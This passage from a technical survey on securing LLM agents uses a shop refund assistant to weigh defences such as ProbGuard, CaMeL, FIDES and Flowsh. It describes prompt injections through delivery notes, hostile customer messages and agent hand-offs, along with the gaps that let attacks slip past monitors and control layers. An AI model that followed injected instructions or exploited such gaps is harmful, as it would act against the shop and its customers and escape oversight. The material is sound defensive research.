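- The bad part has a positive weight, α > 0.
- The average score of sentences from the bad part is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text from the bad part, however long, the next sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊. On average, the logarithm of the ratio exceeds some β > 0.

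Therefore, for every ε > 0, there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. That is, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part.

This happens because a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. Before the prompt, the odds of bad to good are α to 1 − α. By Bayes' rule, text that is more probable under the bad part raises these odds, and under the third assumption they can keep rising. Since α sets only the starting odds, the prompt length that suffices grows roughly with log(1/α)/β. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer but only doubles log(1/α).

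Under additional assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extended the result to models with protective instructions in the prompt and to conversations in which each message has a limited length. They also showed that generating several answers and picking the best-behaved one does not guarantee good behaviour. The result about instructions matters most for the shop, because a rule in the prompt gives only finite protection.

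The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real agents. The paper's abstract refers to "any behavior that has a finite probability", which is broader than the formal conditions. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also requires the bad part to remain distinguishable over text of any length. A model that makes occasional random errors, with no lasting pattern, may not have such a part. A real model's context is also finite, and the shop can limit message length, so a prompt that exists in theory may not fit.

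The scores apply to single sentences, whereas Rule 1 concerns the order of tool calls. MemFlow's results make it plausible to treat "acts before verifying" as a behaviour with its own bad part, but the theorem does not establish this. The paper's experiments used LLaMA models, which are long out of date and had none of the adversarial training that OpenAI describes for Astra. Such training might reduce β as well as α, and a smaller β would require longer prompts. The theorem gives reason to doubt that lowering α is enough, but it does not prove that every current agent will break Rule 1. It also does not apply to a tool that refuses unverified calls, because it concerns only what the model produces.

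### If violations become very rare

Models have clearly become more resistant. The September figures show this, and The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. Engineers accept small failure rates elsewhere, such as when radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory. If even the best possible attack on the shop's agent worked only once in a billion tries, an attacker with a million tries would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once, which the shop could reasonably tolerate.

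It is hard to show that the rate is so low. The 129 scenarios support a rate below 2.3%, and showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Even those would cover only attacks like the ones tested. An attacker searches for whatever does the most damage, so past failures are a poorer guide to future ones than they are for errors caused by radiation, which does not search. Opus 5's results with the two versions of Shade show how much that search can change the rate. A learned probability model of the agent has the same weakness if its data come from ordinary runs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

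A measured rate also applies only to the model it was measured on. Providers replace their models every few months, and as the Fable 5.1 results show, a request may go to an older model without the shop choosing it. The shop would have to repeat its tests after every such change, while a check inside `get_order` would keep working.

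## Probability bounds and the inputs they cover

A developer who cannot show that an agent never breaks a rule might still show that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit, such as 1 in 1,000 conversations. The developer can do this by counting violations in test conversations or by building a probability model of how the agent moves from one situation to the next. Software can also use the model during a conversation to predict a violation and step in before it happens.

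### A Markov chain for the shop assistant

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state s, the probabilities P(s′ | s) of moving to each possible next state s′, which add up to 1. Using a Markov chain means assuming that the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the system got there.

For Rule 1, the shop can keep the two states of the earlier automaton, "waiting" and "cleared", and add two more. A conversation is "ended" if it finishes before either a successful check or an access to an order, and "unsafe" if the agent accesses an order before the check. Suppose the shop's logs contain 10,000 steps that started in the waiting state:

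| Next state | Steps | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 6,000 | 60% |
| Waiting | 3,000 | 30% |
| Ended | 993 | 9.93% |
| Unsafe | 7 | 0.07% |

Let x be the probability that a waiting agent ever reaches the unsafe state. The agent reaches that state on the next step with probability 0.0007, and with probability 0.3 it is still waiting and faces the same risk again. So x = 0.0007 + 0.3x, which gives x = 0.001, or one conversation in 1,000. The probability is zero for a cleared agent, because Rule 1 then allows everything.

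Probabilistic temporal logic adds such numbers to the formulas used earlier for flow rules. The formula P≥0.999 [G ¬unsafe] is true of a state if a run from that state has at least a 99.9% chance of never becoming unsafe. The waiting state just meets this requirement. With P=? in place of P≥0.999, the formula becomes a query for the probability itself. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can calculate this probability for much larger chains.

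Deadlines fit the same form. For the rule "a closing reply follows every refund within three steps", the state includes a countdown that starts at the refund, and the run becomes unsafe if the countdown expires before the reply.

### How ProbGuard predicts a violation

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built ProbGuard, the monitor whose household robot appeared earlier, around a chain of this kind. It works in four steps.

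An expert first describes the danger using true-or-false facts. For example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen beyond a set time while the stove is on. The facts for this rule are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. These three facts give at most eight states, and the expert rules out impossible states and transitions.

Software then converts recorded runs into these states and counts the transitions. A rare transition may be missing from the recordings, so the software adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

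P̂(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all recorded moves from s, and k(s) is the number of possible next states. With little data, the added 1 can affect the estimate more than the data do. Suppose the shop had only 30 recorded conversations, with 43 steps from the waiting state: 26 to cleared, 13 back to waiting, 4 to ended and none to unsafe. The estimated chance of a violation would be zero without the added 1 and 3% with it, while the true chance in this example is 0.1%.

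In the third step, a model checker calculates the probability that the robot will stay safe, given its current state. The chain does not change during a run, so the software can calculate these probabilities in advance and look them up within 50 milliseconds.

Finally, ProbGuard intervenes if the probability falls below a threshold θ. It can halt the agent, call a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its chance of staying safe is 86%, below the 90% threshold, so ProbGuard adds a warning that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

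This approach suits dangers that build up gradually, such as an unattended stove, but it has little information to use under Rule 1. At every step in the four-state chain, a waiting agent has a 99.9% chance of staying safe. A threshold above that would trigger at the start of every conversation, and a lower threshold would trigger only after the violation. The shop would need further facts that distinguish risky conversations from ordinary ones.

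### What the sampling guarantee covers

An estimate from recorded runs can be wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this error, provided that the software has recorded enough runs:

Pr( |P̂(safe) − P(safe)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

P(safe) is the true probability of staying safe, P̂(safe) is its estimate, and the outer probability is over the random choice of runs in the sample. The formula means that the estimate is within ε of the true value with confidence at least 1 − δ. Researchers call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

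For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs each. The driving scenarios, on which Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard, require 185 to 1,016 runs each for a weaker guarantee that treats transitions missing from the data as impossible. Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task or scenario, so they acknowledge that none of the chains in their experiments has the guarantee. The experiments test whether the predictions are useful without it.

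An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for the shop, because an estimate of 97% would then mean only that the true figure was probably between 87% and 100%. A standard formula for estimating a single probability from independent runs, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), gives 185 runs for ε = 0.1 and 1.8 million for ε = 0.001. Methods designed for rare events need fewer runs, but still thousands.

The four-state chain treats every waiting agent alike, but in TACT-Bench an attack worked more often after the same customer had completed an honest task. A chain that leaves out such history will give a wrong estimate no matter how many runs it is based on, and the guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

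Like a measured violation rate, the guarantee applies only to the language model that produced the data. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that standard PAC theory does not apply directly to agents because each step depends on earlier context, so the steps in a run are not independent samples. Counting each complete run as one sample avoids this problem if the runs are independent.

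Even a certified prediction limits the violation rate only if the software acts on it. Halting a run cannot violate a safety property, so a monitor that halts whenever the estimated probability of satisfying the property is below θ keeps the violation rate to at most 1 − θ + ε. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 20%. A monitor that only adds a warning does not guarantee such a limit. ProbGuard's warning leaves the choice of action to the model, which then samples from a context that the recorded runs did not contain.

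### ProbGuard's results

Wang and colleagues tested the household monitor on simulated tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is long out of date:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
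| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline completion rate. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the baseline completion rate. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so practically every run that stayed safe also finished its task. With the strictest halting, 87% of runs were neither unsafe nor complete. The monitor must therefore have stopped many runs that would have finished safely, about half of all runs if the tasks were otherwise comparable.

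The warnings look like the better compromise for a household robot, but one run in seven was still unsafe, and these tests did not include an attacker. Text from a hostile user or hostile data could compete with the warning.

The driving tests used Apollo, self-driving software without a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

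### Why ordinary traffic hides an attacker's chances

ProbGuard samples its training inputs uniformly by default, but developers who know what their real traffic looks like can match the inputs to it. Matching real traffic is the right way for a shop to forecast its total number of violations, but not to measure what an attacker can do.

Suppose 99% of the shop's conversations are ordinary and break Rule 1 with a probability of 0.1%. The other 1% are hostile and break it with a probability of 30%. The overall rate is

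0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%

In 10,000 conversations, the 100 hostile ones cause about 30 violations and the 9,900 ordinary ones about 10. A certificate that the violation rate is below 0.5% would therefore be correct for this traffic, even though each attacker has a 30% chance of success on a single attempt and a higher chance with repeated attempts.

The overall rate can also change while the agent stays the same. If the shop had ten times as many honest customers, the rate would fall to about 0.13%, but an attack would be no harder. If hostile conversations rose to 10% of the traffic, the rate would exceed 3%. Since attackers decide how often to attack, past traffic is a poor basis even for a bound on the average rate.

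The same dilution occurs inside tool calls. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied hostile data that changes a field of a call, such as the recipient of a payment. They used conformal risk control, which sets a detector's threshold on labelled examples so that the expected error rate on new examples from the same source stays within a chosen limit. On one benchmark, with a 10% limit for all fields together, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the detector missed every attacked recipient or similar target field. If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that kind. Target fields made up about 12% of fields in their data, so even a 1% overall limit would allow about 8% of them to be wrong.

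Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. If a threshold would let through k bad values among n examples of that kind, they require (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. A limit of α = 1% thus needs at least 99 examples, even if no bad values get through. With a 2% limit, at most 0.3% of target fields were violations across six models from 2024 and 2025. But agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the software rejected the flagged calls, compared with 35.1% without any defence.

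The shop could similarly calculate a limit for hostile conversations alone, which would not depend on how many honest customers it has. But the limit would still depend on which attacks were in the sample. If new inputs come from a different distribution, the limit rises from α to α + d, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An entirely new kind of attack can bring d close to 1, and the limit is then useless. (The guarantee of Rahman and colleagues also covers only the values in the fields, not the order of calls or omitted steps, so it would not establish any of the shop's three rules.)

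*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls average risk over a long series of decisions without assuming anything about the inputs. Because the control applies only to the average, a few attacks can still succeed among many honest conversations.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) shows how much the choice of attacks matters. It reports 95% confidence limits on how often small open-weight models choose a suitable tool. On ordinary collections of tools, the lower limit was 0.69 to 0.75, depending on the model. With hostile entries in the collection, the upper limit on the probability that Llama 3.1 8B chose suitably in all ten rounds was 0.37 if the attacker ignored the model's earlier choices and 0.20 if the attacker adapted to them. Part of the drop comes from requiring a suitable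 choice in all ten rounds, since the upper limit for one round was 0.50. The difference between 0.37 and 0.20 comes from the attacker alone, and Yeon and colleagues say that a stronger attacker might lower the figure further.

### Letting an adversary choose the inputs

A Markov decision process can represent an attacker who picks the best available attack. It is a Markov chain with a choice in each state, so that P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after the choice a. If the attacker makes the choices, the highest achievable probability of a violation, V(s), is the smallest solution of

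V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

with V = 1 in the unsafe state and V = 0 once a violation is no longer possible.

Suppose an attacker can send the shop's agent two kinds of message while it is waiting. After an ordinary message, the probabilities are those in the table above, and the total chance of a violation is 0.1%. After a hostile message, the agent opens an order with probability 3%, ends the conversation with probability 7%, and otherwise keeps waiting. An attacker who sends only hostile messages succeeds with probability x, where x = 0.03 + 0.9x, so x is 30%. No mixture of the two kinds does better, so the worst case is 30% however many honest customers the shop has. If Rule 3 ended the conversation after 20 such steps, the worst case would still be 26%. With more states, the calculation also covers sequences of different choices, such as an honest task followed by an attack.

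In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning a Markov decision process while an agent is running. Software records the agent's actions, updates the transition probabilities, and regularly runs a model checker to compute quantities such as the maximum probability of success and the expected number of cycles until the run ends. A very high expected number of cycles suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, so the software could stop the run. This would give the shop a more flexible form of Rule 3, which could let a slow conversation continue if it was still likely to finish.

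AgentGuard's decision process does not give a worst case against an attacker, because the agent makes all the choices in it. In the example, a software-repair agent chooses a tool, and the outcome, such as whether the tests pass, is random. The maximum probability of success is therefore the probability when the agent makes the most favourable choices. Koohestani presents a proof of concept without measured safety results. Developers must define the states by hand, and the method proves nothing about paths the agent has not yet taken. Continuous learning updates the model as the agent's behaviour changes, but a new attack affects the estimates only after someone has used it.

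A decision process built for security would also miss unknown attacks, because the maximum covers only the choices someone put into the model. If an unlisted third kind of message made the shop's agent open an order 90% of the time, the calculated worst case would still be 30%. This is a realistic concern, because a model built from the attempts of the first version of Shade would have greatly underestimated the second.

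Listing every case is more practical when the inputs are structured data. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) approves an action only if it is safe for every record in a declared set around the one a tool returned. In the paper's example, a payment has a risk score of 0.46, which may be too low by up to 0.10. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if it came from a sanctions check, but the source label may be wrong. The worst combination is a score of 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the software sends the payment to a person. The set excludes invented identities and larger errors, so the guarantee does not apply to an attacker who can produce them.

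The shop could avoid listing messages by letting the adversary in the model choose the agent's tool calls directly. The result would then hold for every possible text. The worst-case probability would be 100% if a waiting agent is able to open an order, because the adversary would make it do so, and zero if software blocks the call. Probabilities in between can come only from parts of the system outside the language model, such as an identity check that sometimes accepts the wrong person or a classifier that sometimes fails to recognise refund terms.

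Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper bounds on probabilities for systems with imperfect parts, such as classifiers. Suppose an agent wants to send two messages to an outside service, and a classifier gives one a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the other a 25% chance. A monitor that checks each message separately and blocks only those above 50% would let both through. The chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, but it can be as high as 70% if they are not. The method uses the highest value that any correlation allows, so the bound holds whether or not the messages are independent.

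It does assume that the attacker cannot influence when the classifier or another tool fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider this justified if the inputs come only from trusted sources or if the tool is robust to manipulation, but they leave others to check this. The assumption is doubtful for the shop's Rule 2, because a hostile user can try to steer the agent towards phrasing that the classifier does not recognise as refund terms. It is easier to defend for an identity check that compares a one-time code with the shop's records, because the text of the conversation does not affect the comparison.

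## Fixing the sequence of steps in advance

Several defences fix the steps, or a program that chooses among them, before the agent reads any data from an outside source. A developer can write the steps once for all customers, or a model can write them for each request. Both approaches stop hostile data from adding steps, but only the first also stops a hostile user from doing so.

### Workflows that a developer writes

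The shop could replace its free agent with a state machine, a program that allows only certain moves from each of its states. A refund conversation would start in "identify", and code would move it to "open order" once `verify_user` found a match. The conversation would then go through "search policy", "state terms" and "pay". A model would still do the language work, such as finding the order number in the customer's message. It could not call `refund` from "identify", because the code for that state would not contain the call.

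Rule 1 then holds on every path, provided the developer wrote the moves correctly. Rule 2 also needs fixed messages in the states before the search, because a model that writes its own replies there could state refund terms. For Rule 3, the code has to count steps, or a customer could keep failing the identity check forever.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a very strict version, the action-selector pattern, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. One of their ten case studies is a customer service agent for a furniture retailer, which is similar to the shop. For this agent, they suggest either the action selector or removing the customer's message from the context before a model words the reply. They do not suggest a plan written by a model,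 which fits their assumption that the main danger here is the customer's own message.

The drawback is that the agent refuses any reasonable request the developers did not foresee. A customer who wants to split a refund between two cards would have to wait for a person.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Developers also make mistakes in workflows, and a test finds a mistake only if it takes the path that contains it. Static checking examines the workflow without running it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for four common agent frameworks. The tool converts a workflow into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the permitted moves between them.

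Agentproof then runs six checks. It looks for exits that no path reaches, steps from which no path leads to an exit, steps with no next step, branching steps with unconditional edges, tool steps that name no tool, and workflows without a human approval step. An optional check, closer to an order rule, deletes all the approval steps from the graph and looks for a remaining path from the start to a sensitive tool. The shop could test Rule 1 in the same way, by deleting the move that follows a successful verification and checking whether `get_order` or `refund` is still reachable.

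Agentproof checks other flow rules by combining the graph with an automaton like the one for Rule 1 and searching all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. A 12-step workflow and a two-state automaton give at most 24 pairs, so the search is quick. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. These numbers don't measure how common such defects are, because the researchers included typical mistakes on purpose. A comparison with simulated runs is more informative. For two kinds of rule, the graph search found the violations that had appeared in 180 random runs. It also found one that had not appeared, an email draft with no human review after it.

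Agentproof's checks leave several gaps. A loop with an exit passes the exit checks even if the model never takes the exit, so passing them does not establish Rule 3. The tool also cannot check whether a rule is the right one. One of the paper's example rules, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval to follow each software deployment, so a workflow that deployed first and asked for approval afterwards would satisfy it. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name.

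Xavier and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope. A framework that changes the graph during a run would need a new check after each change. The method is also of little use for a free agent, whose graph permits every sequence of tool calls.

### Plans that a model writes

A model can write the plan for requests that no developer foresaw. In the plan-then-execute pattern, it turns the user's request into a list of tool calls before it reads anything else, and software then runs them in order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a named manager. The plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the manager's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can alter the body of the email, but it cannot add a third call. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter form, in which software checks the plan against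 security policies before the first step and nothing can change the plan afterwards.

The related patterns differ mainly in how much a model that has read untrusted text can pass on:

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What hostile data can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model never sees the results of its actions | None of the model's choices |
| Plan-then-execute | The list of tool calls is complete before the model reads any results | Inputs that the plan left open |
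| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to results by name and never reads them | The text behind the names |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a whole program in advance | That text, and which of the program's branches runs |

### A refund in CaMeL

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

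Suppose an honest customer asks for a refund on the cracked kettle and gives her email address, postcode and order number. The planner might write this program (simplified here, with `ask_reader` as the call to the second model):

```
customer = verify_user(email, postcode)
if customer.matched:
    order = get_order("7402", owner=customer.id)
    policy = search_policy("damaged goods")
    limit = ask_reader("Refund limit in days?", policy, type=int)
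    if order.days_since_delivery <= limit:
        refund(order.id, order.price, "original card")
        reply("We have refunded your order.")
    else:
        reply("A colleague will contact you.")
else:
    reply("We could not find your account.")
```

The interpreter verifies the customer and opens the order. Suppose the order includes a delivery note where an attacker has asked for a second refund. The interpreter stores the note as part of `order`, and the planner never reads it. The reader then gets the policy passage and must return a whole number. If someone has tampered with the passage, the reader might return 365 instead of 30, and an old order would qualify. But the program contains a single `refund` call, and nothing in the note or the passage can add another.

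*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolation does not protect the values inside a call. CaMeL therefore attaches a capability to every value, recording its origin and permitted uses. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs' capabilities against a policy. For instance, the shop could refuse any refund whose amount depends on a delivery note.

CaMeL guarantees that the run stays within the program, but the program itself may break the shop's rules. If the planner leaves out the first line, for example, the interpreter will run a program that breaks Rule 1. The shop can deal with this by checking the program before it runs, as with a workflow graph. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to CaMeL for this kind of static check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python makes static checks difficult, partly because errors can redirect a program in ways that its text does not show.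 It proposes a simpler language in which every loop has a limit. Such a language would also help with Rule 3, because software could work out the longest possible run in advance.

CaMeL's capability tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the interpreter can treat a value as public even though it reveals a secret, if the secret determined which branch the program skipped. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that isn't tracked, and each failure can reveal a little more information. Both gaps concern data flow, and neither lets hostile text add new steps for a single agent.

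Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that, apart from explicit exceptions, labelled data cannot influence results it should not affect. On simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

### What CaMeL costs

The banking tests also showed that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate. Without the checks, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as Garby and colleagues' agent.

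Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured the effect of the fixed program alone, with no policies, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a central agent delegates work to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to lose less under the restriction, but a maintenance shop would still notice the drop.

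Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that another call was necessary, but the program didn't include one. In other runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used as if it were for the requested dates. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it has not seen.

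CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). The paper notes that CaMeL's programs are typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But CaMeL scored only 27.5% on task completion, while a filter called PromptArmor scored 90% and let 7.5% of attacks through. The percentages are consistent with 40 cases. If so, the two defences differ by two successful attacks, too few to show which is safer. The gap in task completion is much too large to be chance. The better argument for CaMeL is that its fixed program, unlike a filter, doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

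Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model in a test with several cooperating agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Older models account for nearly all of that difference. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. These attacks are evidently too weak to show whether a current model needs the protection.

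All the remaining successful attacks occurred where one agent handed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a central agent put a summary of database records into its instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, so hostile text from the database led it to plan an extra email to an outsider, even though each agent kept to its own program. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the interpreter pass such text separately, where the receiving agent's planner cannot read it, and no attack succeeded. The change lowered average completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

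### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner cannot react to any tool result, even a delivery date from the shop's own database. Information-flow control can be more selective. Software labels each piece of data by its origin, passes that label to anything derived from the data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. A text that combines trusted and untrusted parts counts as untrusted. Labels can also record who may read something, in which case only people allowed to read both of two documents can read a text that draws on them.

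Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied this idea in a system called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The agent still chooses its steps one at a time. Under the basic policy, software allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if everything in the agent's context is trusted. To keep the context trusted, FIDES replaces the untrusted parts of each tool result with variable names. The shop's agent would see an order's date and price but only a variable name in place of the delivery note, so it could choose its next step based on the date. If it read the note, its context would become untrusted and the software would refuse any later refund.

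FIDES can also have a second model without tools read the note and either answer yes or no or pick from a short list. The policy can allow the agent to act on that answer, because it is too short to contain new instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They used GPT-4o, which is long out of date. The second column below shows how many tasks have steps that depend on what the agent reads. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

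| Tasks | Steps depend on the data | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered, on average across the four areas, about 8 of the 42 points lost to the policy checks. Travel is an exception because the policy let many of the travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent lost no points and FIDES only made its work more complicated. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

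The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Hiding the text alone was not enough, because the agent could still ask to read it. The tests did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they do not show how safe those answers are.

Flowsh, the protected command line by Kim and colleagues, extends labels to commands whose effects nobody can predict from their text. It runs each command in isolation and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. The command's output gets a label that combines the labels of all these sources. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command and the policy check have finished. It checks network requests before they leave, because it cannot recall them. A person can approve an action that the policy would otherwise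 block.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and compared it with a sandbox that allowed everything. When no one could approve exceptions, attackers who dictated the model's output succeeded in all 51 attacks in the open sandbox and none of the 40 against Flowsh, but the agent completed only 58.8% of ordinary tasks with Flowsh, compared with 94.1% in the open sandbox. With Flowsh, it completed all 18 runs in which every source was trusted and only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

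### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

These 33 runs illustrate the main objection to fixing steps in advance, which is that people often use an agent because they do not know what a document contains and want the agent to act on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that for an email and calendar assistant, the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. The classification by Costa and colleagues supports this claim for office tasks, only 5% of which have steps that depend on the data, but not for banking or messaging, where the share is over 40%. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, which is correct under their policy, but the user's task is still not done.

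Prepared branches can recover some of this work. The planner writes a path for each result it can anticipate, and the data determine which path runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning ahead seems hard because each click may depend on what is visible. With a single plan written in advance, larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Hostile data may still steer the run into a permitted branch that suits the attacker.

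Suppose the shop's policy requires a photo for damaged items over $100. If only staff can edit the policy, the shop can label it as trusted, and an agent like FIDES can read the rule and ask for the photo. A CaMeL program is written before the rule is looked up, so it would already need a branch for the photo. For cases that no branch covers, the program can end by passing the conversation to a person.

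A person can also approve individual steps, which raised Flowsh's completion rate on the office tasks from 58.8% to 88.2%, with an average of 1.2 requests per completed task. In the open sandbox, a person would have had to approve 6.7 steps per task for the same protection. The approver in these tests was ideal and refused exactly the steps that an attack had caused. Real people are less careful, and Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests may help, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether people then decide better.

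### When the attacker writes the request

Costa and colleagues assume an honest user for FIDES, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that plan-then-execute does not stop attacks in the user's own message. In the shop, a hostile customer might persuade the planner that verification has already happened. The planner would then write a program that starts with `get_order`, and CaMeL would run it as designed. The agent would break Rule 1 but still have control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, because no untrusted document would have changed the plan.

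Labelling the customer's messages as untrusted does not solve this by itself. The context would be untrusted from the first message, so a policy that allows refunds only from a trusted context would block every refund.

A better reply is to let the developer decide which parts of the customer's text may influence which parts of a call. Santos-Grueiro describes a way to do this for hostile documents, which he calls a typed release. Trusted code checks a single value from an untrusted text and releases it for a single field. The call itself needs separate permission, which software uses up when the call runs so that it cannot start a second call. Santos-Grueiro assumes an honest user, but the shop could treat its customers' messages the same way. An order number from the chat could go into `get_order` once software had confirmed that the order belongs to the verified customer, but the same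 message could not fill in a field that records a manager's approval.

The developer can also fix the start of every run and leave the rest to the planner. Code would first verify the customer, then give the planner tools that work only on that customer's orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for their furniture retailer. Even if an attacker dictated the whole program, it could not open another customer's order. It could still request a refund on the attacker's own order after the deadline, so `refund` needs its own rule, which software must apply to each call when the program makes it.

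## Checking each step before it runs

A monitor applies its rules to each call when the agent proposes it. This doesn't require a plan, so the agent can still choose its steps one at a time and react to what it reads.

### Why the model's reliability does not matter

The model only proposes steps, and separate software decides which ones run. If a monitor lets a call through only when the trace will still obey Rule 1 afterwards, the trace obeys the rule at every length, even if an attacker dictates every proposal. This guarantee depends on four conditions:

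- Every call that the rules cover passes through the monitor.
- The monitor's record of earlier steps is accurate, and so is any data it looks up.
- The rules express what the shop actually wants.
- If the monitor cannot reach a decision, it refuses the call.

The tool runner can require proof of approval for every call, so that none bypasses the monitor. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a product from Fatmi's own company that works this way. Its tool runner accepts only calls with a signed approval, which is valid only for that exact action under the current version of the policy. In tests, all 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did 10,000 calls through a different software library.

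Fatmi also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 for normal operation, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval. Taken literally, 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, but if any of those requests did execute, the system did not meet the first condition.

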